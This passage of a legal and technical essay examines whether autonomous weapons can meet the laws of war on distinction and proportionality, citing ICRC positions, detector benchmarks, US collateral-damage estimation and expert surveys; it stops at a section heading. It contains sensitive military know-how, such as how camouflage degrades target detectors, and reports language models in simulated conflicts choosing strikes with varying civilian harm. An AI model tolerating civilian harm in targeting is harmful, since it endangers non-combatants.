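Wounded soldiers who keep moving are also hard to classify. A soldier with a shattered leg who goes on shooting is a lawful target, while one crawling in agony away from his rifle probably is not. The ICRC notes that a person who has been hit may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy line to surrender and get medical help. A machine that treats movement towards it as a threat would fire on the person trying to surrender. A soldier's status can also change within seconds, so a correct classification may be out of date by the time the munition arrives.

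Surrender depends partly on convention, and conventions differ between armies. The ICRC notes that Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States, Canada and Côte d'Ivoire treat it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier without a flag may lay down his weapon and raise his hands, but the ICRC warns that in sensor data this could look much like a soldier about to shoulder a weapon. The machine has to interpret a sequence of movements, and whether the soldier may lawfully be attacked depends on how that sequence ends.

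An ambulance loses its special protection if its crew uses it, outside its medical work, to harm the enemy, for example by carrying ammunition to the front. Even then, an attacker must normally give a warning first and wait to see if the crew heeds it. Spotting ammunition would not be enough to justify an attack, since medics may lawfully carry rounds they have just taken from the wounded. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard image detector finding the red cross on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. A simple machine can respect distinction by sparing every marked ambulance, even if some ammunition gets through, because the law never obliges anyone to fire. But the weapon's owner may become unwilling to let that ammunition through if the enemy starts to abuse the emblem.

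### The critics and their opponents

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a founder of ICRAC, set out the best-known technical case against compliance in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012). He raised problems with sensors, context and the translation of legal terms into code, much the same obstacles that Heyns would list a year later. He was more specific about translation, arguing that Additional Protocol I defines civilians only negatively, as people who do not belong to the armed forces, and so gives programmers no definition they can turn into code.

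Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic made a similar argument in *Losing Humanity* (2012). In their example, a frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it. Human Rights Watch has since extended its case to human rights law, most recently in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025).

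Sharkey's complaint about code holds up less well today than the rest of his argument, because modern recognition software learns from labelled examples and does not need a written definition of a civilian. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes training such software on the many combat videos available online. The software would learn to recognise people who are actively fighting and would exclude everyone else as a target. But people would have to label the videos, and a video often doesn't show what the label depends on. Someone labelling footage of the farmer would need to know who he was shooting at and why. The proposal is also slightly more cautious than the law requires, since a sleeping soldier is a lawful target.

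Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, both American military lawyers, answered the critics in *Out of the Loop* (2013) by pointing out that not every battlefield contains civilians. A machine might attack a tank formation in a remote desert, or warships on the high seas far from shipping lanes, and in those places it needs to recognise only the tank or the ship. They added that modern sensors can measure speed, type of propulsion, material, sound and electronic emissions as well as outline.

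Human Rights Watch replied in *Making the Case* (2016) that such narrow examples do not justify the weapons, because armed forces that owned them would probably use them more widely. That prediction about commanders may be right, but it doesn't show that using the machine in the desert would be unlawful.

A better reply to the argument from empty places is that even a battle between two armies in an empty desert will produce many wounded and surrendering soldiers. The argument therefore works well for a weapon that attacks tanks, ships and radars, but much less well for one that attacks infantry.

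Schmitt and Thurnher also thought that engineers could build the doubt rule into a weapon. The machine would calculate how likely it was that the person in view was a lawful target, and fire only if that likelihood passed a set level. Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, accepted this possibility in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014). Like Heyns, he thought a machine could wait to fire until the person's conduct showed whether they were a lawful target.

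A programmed threshold would at least be explicit, unlike a frightened young soldier's sense of doubt. But someone has to choose the number, and the Protocol does not contain one. The UK's standard of "substantial" doubt would presumably set a lower bar for attack than a plain reading of Article 50. The threshold is also useful only if the machine's estimate of likelihood is accurate where it is operating, which depends on information the machine cannot get by observing one person.

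### A worked illustration

In an invented example, a machine flags 95% of the lawful targets it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians or civilian vehicles. An army uses it in a town where 100 of the 10,000 inhabitants are fighters, and then in a desert where 90 of 100 vehicles are tanks.

| | Town | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets present | 100 fighters | 90 tanks |
| Civilians or civilian vehicles present | 9,900 | 10 |
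| Lawful targets flagged | 95 | about 86 |
| Civilians or civilian vehicles flagged | 99 | 0.1 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 49% | 99.9% |

In the town, more than half of the people the machine picks out are civilians. In the desert, it would wrongly flag one civilian vehicle in about ten such operations. The machine is equally good at telling targets from civilians in both places, but the town has more civilians for it to misidentify.

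In general, if p is the share of lawful targets among everything the machine examines, s the share of lawful targets it flags, and f the share of civilians it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

In the town p is 0.01, and in the desert it is 0.9. For 99% of the flags in the town to be correct, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, or one civilian wrongly flagged in every 10,000.

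This affects the programmed doubt rule. Suppose the machine learned from a set of pictures in which half the people were fighters. Among those pictures, 99% of the people it flagged would be fighters, so it might report 99% confidence each time it flagged someone. An engineer who had set the threshold at 95% would think the weapon very cautious. In the town, it would clear all 194 of those people for attack, and 99 of them would be civilians. To correct this, somebody has to give the machine a rough estimate of how many fighters are in the area, which depends on military intelligence and keeps changing.

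Real conditions could be worse than the illustration because the civilians a machine wrongly flags are unlikely to be a random selection. They would include the farmer with the rifle and the children with toy guns, and the same software would probably flag them again on a second look. A real machine would also have different error rates in a town and in a desert.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

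Sharkey wrote in the year that deep learning began to transform image recognition, so his pessimism about sensors needs checking against recent results. Most published tests are about vehicles. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, names them correctly, draws accurate boxes around them and raises fewer false alarms. The detector scored 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage, but 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting or special camouflage coverings. With foliage alone, it scored 54.1.

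Stein and colleagues then used an image generator to paint artificial camouflage onto the training photographs. The score on real camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss, although the detector had never trained on a real photograph of one. Performance on vehicles without camouflage did not suffer. The weakness was therefore partly a shortage of suitable pictures, which an army could fix. The test photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground, with the vehicle still clearly visible. The main difficulty was telling similar types apart, such as a Leopard 2 from a T-90. Such a mistake could lead to an attack on a friendly tank, but not on a civilian vehicle such as a bus.

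Accuracy can also vary from one piece of footage to the next. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier on 289 images of military vehicles cut from three videos filmed in Ukraine. It identified the type of vehicle correctly in 81% of cases in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third, depending on the quality of the video. They had not trained the classifier for this task, so a purpose-built one should do better. They mainly wanted to find such failures before deployment. They explain that nobody can test an image classifier on every possible input, and their method, which used AI to group and describe a classifier's mistakes, was not yet good enough to replace human checking. This matters for the rule against indiscriminate weapons, because a commander who doesn't know the conditions in which a weapon fails cannot avoid using it in those conditions.

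The lowest scores come from software that had never been trained on military scenes. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of freely available detectors on new footage from a French military site and a Norwegian test range, including scenes with snow, rain, trees in the way and small, distant objects. The best detector reached an average precision of nearly 30%. Extra training on drone pictures of Chinese cities improved results from the air but worsened them from the ground. They concluded that a capable system still needs training data from the setting where it will work. Their result is therefore much more relevant to a weapon assembled from free software than to one whose maker has such data.

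Liezenga and colleagues put tanks, cars and vans into a single "vehicle" class and all people into a single "person" class, so a detector could have scored 100% on their test without distinguishing a soldier from a civilian. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, included a "soldier" class alongside tanks, artillery and four other kinds of military target. Their small detector found between 56% and 67% of the targets, depending on the viewing conditions, and between 25% and 38% of its detections were wrong. But they had no class for civilians, so their figures do not measure how often the detector would mistake a civilian for a soldier. They also produced the night, thermal and fog conditions by applying filters to ordinary photographs. A colour filter adds no information about heat, so the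 "thermal" result is not a test of a thermal camera.

The evidence on injury comes from medical research on machines that find and help the wounded. *ATRACT* (2026) describes a system that combines drone video with body-worn sensors to help battlefield medics decide whom to treat first. The system classified casualties' actions correctly 85.7% of the time on its developers' own recordings. The sensors measure heart rate, breathing and movement. An army can fit them to its own soldiers, but an autonomous weapon would have to spare enemy casualties, who will not be wearing them.

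Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage*, tested their software on two missions, with 11 and 9 casualties, in the field scenarios of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A version that relied on vision alone made the right overall triage assessment for 14% of casualties. Adding a model that encoded medical experts' knowledge of how symptoms go together raised this to 53%, and raised the share of cases the system could assess at all from 31% to 95%. The sample is small, and triage demands finer distinctions than deciding whether someone can still fight. Still, the improved system failed to assess nearly half of the casualties correctly, even though this was its only job and nobody was trying to deceive it. Its gains over the vision-only version also show how quickly a better design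 can improve poor results.

None of these experiments tested whether a machine can recognise surrender or separate fighters from civilians. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* is optimistic that software can learn to spot protected symbols, basic signs of surrender and potentially people who are hors de combat, and calls these problems "easy to difficult, but not impossible". However, it demonstrated only recognition of the red cross. Progress since 2021 has been fast enough that its optimism may prove justified for clear, conventional gestures, but better cameras do not reveal the farmer's motives.

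General-purpose language models might help with context, since they can reason about a described scene, which a tank detector cannot do. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics rules, and found "critical gaps". The benchmark uses written questions, so it does not test whether a model can detect that a man has dropped his rifle, which it would need to do to apply Article 41.

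Armed forces may have better unpublished results, but their weapons will face people trying to fool them. The ICRC points out that an enemy may hack or deceive an autonomous weapon or take countermeasures against it, which makes it less reliable in war than in peacetime tests. A tank crew needs only branches and netting to create the conditions in which Stein and colleagues' detector scored 30 points lower.

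### Weapons aimed at people

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. In August 2026, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly called for a treaty prohibiting anti-personnel autonomous weapons and those whose effects the user cannot predict (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). They warned that states "cannot afford to remain passive" when engineers who work on the technology are themselves asking for limits (Al-Monitor, 2026). In November, after thirteen years of UN talks, governments had still not agreed binding rules (Overton, *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*, 2026). On 3 December, the ICRC argued in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) that a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons was now urgent.

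In its March 2026 position paper, the ICRC argues that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot know in advance exactly what it will strike. The user can therefore comply with distinction only if the weapon's targets will probably have the same legal status when it strikes as when it was switched on. Enemy tanks usually keep the same status, but people's status often changes because they surrender, are wounded, or stop taking part in the fighting. The signs of these changes are too numerous and too dependent on context to capture in a target profile. The ICRC therefore finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using such weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations.

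It also makes an argument based on IHL's ban on denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A commander who releases a swarm of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or unconsciousness can expect some of them to strike people who are already out of the fight. Depending on how he uses them, this could amount to denying quarter even if no civilian is within fifty miles, so the desert example does not answer this argument.

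The ICRC cites landmines as a precedent. States first tried restrictions and precautions, and in 1997 many agreed to ban anti-personnel mines while leaving anti-vehicle mines to other rules. The ICRC proposes a similar division for autonomous weapons, banning those that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature. The second rule would exclude hotels, bridges and requisitioned trucks as targets.

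The main objection to the ban is that it would prohibit some lawful attacks. Suppose a weapon could reliably recognise uniforms, raised hands and motionless bodies, and a commander used it for ten minutes against a trench far from any civilians. If it made no more mistakes than the law tolerates, it is hard to say which rule of distinction the commander would have broken. Schmitt and Thurnher opposed banning the weapons while their capabilities were still unknown. The patient machine Sassòli describes might spare people whom a frightened soldier would shoot, and a permanent ban would prevent armies from using it even if engineers managed to build it.

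The division between people and objects is also imprecise, because a weapon that destroys a tank normally kills the crew. Its sensors may not detect that a crew member has opened the hatch and is waving a shirt to surrender. The ICRC's proposal would still class this weapon as one aimed at an object. The proposal reduces the number of judgements about people that a machine has to make, but some remain.

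The ICRC also says its proposed ban reflects present practice, in which armed forces use autonomous weapons against objects, and would work best if states adopted it before anyone developed anti-personnel ones. If Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, is right that autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut two years earlier, practice has already changed and states have missed the chance to act before such weapons existed. Their use doesn't show that they comply with the law, and it may make a ban more urgent.

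On present evidence, the ICRC has the stronger argument about risk. Nobody has published a test in which a machine reliably recognised surrender or wounds among enemy soldiers who were not wearing its sensors, and a commander who relies on that ability needs some reason to believe it works. But the ICRC says only that lawful use against people is difficult to envisage, and that failing to recognise surrender "may" amount to denying quarter, depending on the circumstances. It is asking for a new treaty partly because existing law does not plainly forbid every such weapon. Burt's "they will not" went further, and he applied it to weapons aimed at tanks as well as people.

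## Proportionality: whether a machine can weigh civilian harm against military advantage

A weapon that recognises every lawful target can still break the rule of proportionality, for example by attacking a radar on the roof of an apartment block. Some critics accept that machines may learn to recognise radars but doubt that any machine could judge whether the harm to the people living below would be excessive. Heyns reported that this assessment is widely understood to require human judgement.

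### The parts of the rule

Article 51(5)(b) requires an attacker to compare the civilian harm "expected" from an attack with the military advantage "anticipated". Because only these forecasts count, a commander who expects to kill fifty civilians for a trivial gain breaks the rule even if the bomb fails to explode.

The Protocol does not specify how to treat uncertain harm. A one-in-ten chance of killing ten people and the certainty of killing one have the same expected number of deaths, but a commander might reasonably fear the first more. It also does not specify how far along a chain of consequences the attacker must look. Bombing a power station at night may kill nobody at the site but several patients in a hospital that loses its electricity.

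The other forecast is the military advantage "anticipated" from the attack, which must be "concrete and direct". Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the advantage should be substantial and relatively close, and attackers should disregard gains that are barely perceptible or would appear only in the long term. An attacker can therefore count the destruction of shells that an enemy brigade will fire tomorrow, but not the hope that bombing will eventually make the enemy's population tired of the war.

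Whether civilian harm is "excessive" depends on how it compares with the expected military advantage, so the number of expected deaths alone cannot determine it. Five expected civilian deaths might be lawful in an attack on an army's headquarters, while one might be excessive in an attack on a lorry carrying blankets.

### The reasonable commander

NATO bombed Yugoslavia from March to June 1999 and killed about 500 civilians. The prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia, set up a committee to advise her on whether to investigate. The committee reported in 2000 that no incident it reviewed required an investigation. It also said that proportionality is much easier to state than to apply, because an attacker often has to compare "unlike quantities and values", such as innocent lives and the capture of a particular objective.

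The committee thought some cases were clear. Nobody may bomb a refugee camp whose only military significance is that people there are knitting socks for soldiers. An air strike on an ammunition dump, on the other hand, does not become unlawful merely because a farmer is ploughing nearby. For the cases in between, the committee listed four questions that the rule leaves unresolved:

- what relative values to give the military advantage and the civilian harm;
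- what to include in each total;
- over what period and area to measure;
- how much danger a commander must accept for his own forces in order to spare civilians.

Autonomous weapons make the last question easier to answer. For part of the 1999 campaign, NATO kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet, where pilots may have been unable to check a target with the naked eye. An uncrewed weapon can fly lower and wait longer, and its owner risks losing only the machine. Better sensors do little to help answer the other three questions.

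The committee proposed that the "reasonable military commander" should determine the relative values of civilian harm and military advantage. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh these differently, and that commanders from different armies would not always agree in close cases. But it expected that in many cases reasonable commanders would agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

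The tribunal's judges made the test more exact in December 2003, when they convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo (ICTY, *Case No. IT-98-29-T*). They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. For a criminal conviction, the prosecution must also prove that the accused launched the attack wilfully and knew the circumstances that created that expectation. Broude and Levy (2019) explain in *Outcome Bias and Expertise* that investigators must disregard the outcome and consider only what was known when the commander decided.

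The Statute of the International Criminal Court treats a disproportionate attack as a war crime only if the harm is "clearly" excessive, so an attack can break the proportionality rule without being a war crime. The committee read "clearly" as limiting criminal responsibility to cases where the excess was obvious.

The Galić test has a factual part and an evaluative part. A machine might well handle the factual part better than a tired officer, by making better use of the available information. The evaluative part would not require it to find the one correct way to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, since reasonable commanders may differ. But its decisions would have to stay within the range that such commanders could defend, and somebody would have to know roughly where that range ends.

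### One strike or the whole attack

Armies often gain far more from several strikes together than from any one of them. Before a landing, a commander may bomb bridges a hundred miles away to mislead the enemy about where his troops will come ashore. The deception may save the landing even if the loss of any one bridge hardly matters. When the UK joined the Protocol, it declared that it understood the anticipated advantage to mean that of the attack "considered as a whole". The Statute of the International Criminal Court similarly refers to the "overall" advantage.

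This reading could be abused. If an attacker could justify every strike by the value of the entire campaign, hardly any civilian harm would be excessive. An attacker who counts the whole advantage should therefore also count the whole harm. In the Galić trial, the prosecution wanted the judges to assess the advantage separately for each sniping and shelling incident. The judges in Kupreškić, another of the tribunal's cases, suggested that repeated attacks in the "grey area" might together be unlawful even if no single one clearly was. The committee was cautious about this idea. It thought that lawful attacks do not add up to a crime merely because there are many of them, and that the judges must have meant to compare civilian victims overall with the goals of the campaign.

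Whether proportionality is judged for each strike or for the whole release matters a great deal with autonomous weapons, because one person can release many at once. If a commander releases fifty munitions and each is likely to kill one civilian, every strike may look acceptable by itself, but the release as a whole is likely to kill fifty. The commander has to compare that total with the combined military advantage, and the munitions cannot enforce a limit on total civilian deaths unless they share a running count.

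### How armed forces estimate civilian harm

Armed forces use collateral damage estimation to predict the harm an attack will do to civilians. The US Department of Defense's *Damage Estimate Methodology* (2015), since replaced, describes the procedure in detail. Analysts work through up to five levels and stop as soon as the risk is low enough.

1. They confirm the target's identity, check that it is a valid military target, and draw a danger area around it large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory. If they find no civilians, civilian objects or special hazards inside, such as a chemical plant, the forces may use any of those weapons.
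2. Otherwise, they redraw the area on the assumption that the forces will use only precision-guided weapons.
3. They redraw it again for a particular warhead and method of delivery.
4. They take account of how strong the nearby buildings are, and normally require a fuze setting that makes the warhead explode underground or inside the target.
5. If civilians or civilian objects are still inside the danger area, they estimate the number of casualties.

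Civilians can still be at risk when the result is "low", because in the first three levels the edge of the danger area lies where a person standing in the open has just under a 10% chance of serious injury.

For each affected building or open space, the fifth level uses this formula:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor.

Analysts take the number of people from a regional table, with separate figures for day and night, unless they have better intelligence. The casualty factor is 1 where the weapon's effects are strongest and 0.25 for people indoors in the outer part of the danger area. Suppose an apartment block has 6,000 square feet of floor space, and a quarter of it, 1,500 square feet, is in that outer part. If the table gives six people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day, the estimate is 1.5 × 6 × 0.25 =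 2.25 casualties at night and 1.5 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.75 by day. Analysts add up the results for all the buildings and round up, which in this example gives three casualties at night and one by day.

They then compare the total with the casualty cutoff value, a number set by the president, the defence secretary or a senior regional commander. If the value were two, the analysts would mark this target "day attack only". If the estimate is above the value at every hour, the defence secretary or the president decides whether to attack, unless they have delegated the decision.

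Computers can do nearly all of this, and the Pentagon already had automated tools for it in 2015. A weapon could carry the same tables and update the estimate in flight. But the estimate has large gaps. It doesn't account for weapons failing to work as designed, secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition stored at the target, or people whose presence analysts cannot reasonably predict, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. The Department of Defense called the estimates "perishable" and warned commanders never to treat them as a precise casualty count. In a footnote, it added that most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets, so even a careful estimate can be useless if the attacker fails at distinction.

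The procedure estimates civilian harm, but there is no equivalent procedure for military advantage. Before any attack, somebody must answer five questions. Tables, measurements or formulas support the first four. The fifth is whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and for this the commander must use "sound judgment", with the estimate as only one input. The cutoff value does not measure military advantage either, since it mainly determines who may approve the strike. An estimate of one casualty is below a cutoff of two, but the attack is still unlawful if the target has almost no military value.

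The Pentagon removed the cutoff value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily, a trade publication. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended such values as "critical" because they make people discuss what level of civilian casualties is acceptable before the fighting starts. If a programmer turned the cutoff into a firing rule, the weapon would hold fire when estimated civilian casualties were above it, but when they were below it, the weapon would attack without the further judgement that American commanders are supposed to exercise.

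### A strike on a supply depot

An invented example separates the parts of the task. A commander wants to destroy an enemy supply depot. He decides that its loss would justify up to three expected civilian deaths, enters that cap in an autonomous weapon and launches it. On arrival, the weapon's software calculates a 20% chance that a bus carrying 20 civilians is inside the blast area. If the bus is not there, one bystander is. The expected number of deaths is

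0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8.

This is above the cap, so the weapon circles. A few minutes later its sensors rule out the bus, the figure falls to 1, and the weapon may fire. Before it does, the enemy abandons the depot.

| Moment | Expected deaths | Within the cap of 3? | Does the reason for the cap still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus may be present | 4.8 | No | Yes |
| Sensors rule out the bus | 1 | Yes | Yes |
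| Enemy abandons the depot | 1 | Yes | No |

The software can recalculate the expected deaths whenever it receives new images. It may do this better than the American procedure, which would leave out a passing bus unless analysts had precise information about it. But the harm is the same in the last two rows, so the weapon could not determine from the harm calculation alone that it should stop.

A good camera might still help in this version, because it could see empty shelves or departing lorries. An abandoned depot has probably also ceased to be a military objective, so attacking it would fail the test of distinction too. The case is harder if the depot is still full and guarded, but the brigade that needed the supplies surrendered an hour ago on the other side of the country. The depot may still be a lawful target, because another unit could use the supplies, but destroying it now gains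 much less. To lower the cap, somebody has to know how the campaign is going and what the commander's own side plans to do next.

Headquarters could send the weapon a new cap while the radio link works, but armies want autonomous weapons partly for places where the enemy jams such links. A commander who expects to lose contact could make the cap expire after a short time, so the weapon does not fire based on an outdated valuation.

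The cap also hides a choice about risk. If p is the probability that the bus is present, the weapon may fire when

20p + (1 − p) ≤ 3,

which means when p is no more than about 10.5%. At 10%, the expected number of deaths is 2.9 and the weapon fires, although one such strike in ten would kill everyone on a full bus. The word "expected" in the Protocol does not oblige anyone to use a mathematical average. A cautious commander could add a second limit, for example that the weapon must hold fire while the chance of a bus is above 1%. Software can apply either limit, but it cannot determine which one the commander ought to choose.

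### Whether only people can do the weighing

The roboticist Noel Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose a weapon and an aiming point that keep civilian harm low, and he thinks software could help with this. The hard problem is to decide whether the military advantage justifies the remaining harm. He knows of no way to measure the two on a common scale, and thinks the decision needs a person who understands the wider situation and can answer for it. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* that no programmer could prepare a robot for the endless variety of situations in a war, and that the "reasonable commander" standard presupposes human judgement and experience.

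The critics' objection is partly about information. The weapon at the depot had no information about the surrendered brigade. That is a serious problem, but a young officer who launches a missile may not know about the brigade either, and both depend on information from headquarters. People also face the separate problem of lacking a common scale, since no officer has a formula for converting a depot into lives. The critics reply that people can reach a defensible judgement without one, by drawing on experience and an understanding of what a death means. If so, a machine that reached the same conclusions might still lack something morally important. That would be a reason to keep people involved, but it would not show that the machine's attacks caused excessive harm.

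Schmitt and Thurnher answered the critics by accepting that machines were unlikely to judge military advantage well on their own in the near future, but they argued that a commander could make that judgment in advance. The commander could set the maximum civilian harm allowed for each type of target, such as a single tank, and the weapon could compare its own estimate of the harm with that limit. The limits would have to be conservative, and people would need to adjust them as the fighting changed.

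A single cap on expected civilian deaths for all tanks is bound to be crude, because a tank leading an assault has more military value than one waiting for repairs. If the cap suits the less valuable tank, the weapon will pass up some lawful attacks, which the law allows, but if it suits the average tank, the weapon will sometimes cause excessive harm. Enemies may also learn the cap, and a unit that knows a weapon holds fire above three expected deaths has an incentive to keep four civilians beside each vehicle. Using civilians as shields is unlawful, but the Galić judges held that one side's failure to keep civilians away from its forces does not release the other from the proportionality rule.

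Sassòli was fairly optimistic about distinction but considered military advantage a much more serious obstacle, because the value of a target keeps changing with the commander's plans and with what both sides do. He argued that even a perfectly programmed machine could not apply the proportionality rule unless people constantly updated the machine on operations and plans. He also wanted lawyers and armed forces to develop more objective indicators of what counts as excessive civilian harm, which would help human attackers as well.

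In *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), Jeroen van den Boogaard, a Dutch specialist in IHL, concluded that autonomous weapons cannot make proportionality assessments on their own at the operational or strategic level, where commanders plan campaigns and decide what each attack is for. But he did not think this made every use of them unlawful, because he expected people to remain involved in those decisions. On this view, planners would decide how much military advantage destroying a depot would bring, and the weapon would check on arrival whether the conditions they had assumed still held.

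All three replies concede a good deal to the critics, since people still estimate the target's value, but they do not give up autonomy. The depot weapon selects the moment and engages the target without further human intervention, which satisfies the definition Burt accepted. So he could have been right that machines will never have the human ability to estimate value, and still wrong to conclude that autonomous weapons will not comply. That conclusion holds only for a weapon that must estimate the target's value itself, or one that stays in the field after its commander's estimate has gone out of date.

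There is almost no civilian harm to weigh when a ship's gun shoots down a missile far out at sea. The judgement is harder when the same gun protects a base inside a city, because its shells and the wreckage of the missile may land on people.

### How far human experts agree

If proportionality needs human judgement, it matters how consistently people exercise it. Daniel Statman, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, and four colleagues tested this in an experiment published in the *European Journal of International Law* as *Unreliable Protection* (2020). *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), an earlier research report in Hebrew, describes the design and results at length.

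The researchers recruited 1,483 people: 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American or Israeli officers, and 960 members of the public in the United States. Each read about two planned air attacks in random order, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. The descriptions made clear that no less harmful attack would achieve the same result, so that participants would not confuse proportionality with necessity. Participants who considered the target legitimate then said how many civilian deaths would be acceptable. They could name a maximum, or answer that no deaths would be acceptable, that almost any number would be, or that they could not give a reasoned answer. The researchers told them to ignore injuries and damage to buildings, which made the task simpler than a real one.

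The answers below are from those who named a maximum. Each range covers the middle half of the group's answers.

| Target and group | Number of answers | Median deaths allowed | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters: academics | 66 | 125 | 50–500 |
| Headquarters: officers | 99 | 50 | 30–200 |
| Headquarters: public | 196 | 47.5 | 10–100 |
| Air base: academics | 69 | 50 | 15–100 |
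| Air base: officers | 99 | 50 | 20–100 |
| Air base: public | 160 | 40 | 12–100 |

For the headquarters, a quarter of these academics would have accepted no more than 50 deaths, while another quarter would have accepted 500 or more. A few enormous answers raised the officers' average for the headquarters to 11,448, although the median was 50. The table probably understates the disagreement, because it leaves out everyone who said that no deaths would be acceptable or that almost any number would be.

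Expertise helped in some ways. Academics and officers chose those two extreme answers less often than the public, whose choices were spread fairly evenly over the three substantive options. Both expert groups also tended to allow more deaths for the more valuable target, as the rule requires, while the public did not do so reliably. Statman and colleagues concluded that the experts understood the principle in the abstract but could not agree on how to apply it. Neither the academics' field nor the officers' combat experience explained the spread. Nationality made a clearer difference, with Israeli officers tolerating fewer civilian deaths than American ones, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said there that they had hoped experts could supply the coefficient that converts military value into permitted deaths, but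 that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

Participants in the experiment answered a questionnaire without staff, intelligence reports or a legal adviser. Both targets were fairly important, so the results reveal little about a lone tank or a supply depot. Even so, the spread of answers undermines the idea that trained people share a reliable sense of proportion that machines lack. If a weapon allowed up to 100 deaths in an attack on the headquarters, that limit would fall within the middle half of the answers from academics, from officers and from the public.

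The same result makes it much harder to show that a machine has got the answer right. Engineers can test a tank detector against photographs whose contents they know, but they have no agreed answers for testing a proportionality program. They could train it to give the officers' median of 50, but Statman and colleagues point out that no experiment can establish whether a value judgement is true, and that experts may all make the same mistake.

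The disagreement therefore supports machines that apply a limit chosen by a named commander much more than machines that work out the limit themselves. It also supports setting that limit low. Three-quarters of the officers who gave a number for the headquarters would have accepted 30 deaths or more. A cap of five for the same target would avoid most of the dispute about where "excessive" begins, but would rule out some attacks that many officers would consider lawful.

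Some responses to the experiment suggest judging proportionality without relying on numbers. Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, wants to focus on the procedure an army follows before an attack and how it investigates the harm afterwards. A machine could do well by that standard, since it can record every estimate it makes. *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), by three of the original researchers, suggests viewing the rule through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character of the person who acts. On that view, a fixed cap on deaths seems a poor substitute for a decent and experienced commander. But if one decent commander would accept 50 deaths and another 500, it is hard to say which is right.

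### Language models in simulated wars

A language model could in principle do more than apply a cap, because it can read a description of the campaign and produce its own assessment of a target's worth. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) compared the civilian harm expected from strikes that three models chose in simulated conflicts. It measured the average expected harm from each model's strikes on protected or dual-use targets (those that serve both civilians and the military) and the expected harm from its worst strike in each simulation. Llama 3.1 had the highest expected harm on both measures. Gemini 2.5 generally had the lowest, though it was close to GPT-4o. The region of the conflict made little difference, apart from one effect on the worst strikes in the Middle East.

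Much stronger models have since replaced these three. The measures also record only the harm, so they do not show whether a model accepted more harm when the military advantage was greater. Strikes on protected targets may also break the rule of distinction before the question of proportionality arises. Still, the comparison shows that the tolerance for harm depended mainly on the choice of model.

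Human officers also differ from one another, as the experiment with the headquarters and the air base shows. But an unusually permissive officer affects only the attacks he approves, while an army might install the same model in thousands of weapons. A routine software update could then change how many civilian deaths all of them allow, without any commander having decided on the change.

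## Whether the law requires a human to make the judgment

Some critics think the law requires a person to make the judgement, as well as requiring the judgement to be right. They would call an autonomous weapon's attacks unlawful even if it never misidentified a target and never caused more civilian harm than a reasonable commander would accept. If they are correct, no improvement in sensors or software can make autonomous weapons lawful. Burt's "they will not" would then be true, although he did not give this reason for it.

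### The people Article 57 addresses

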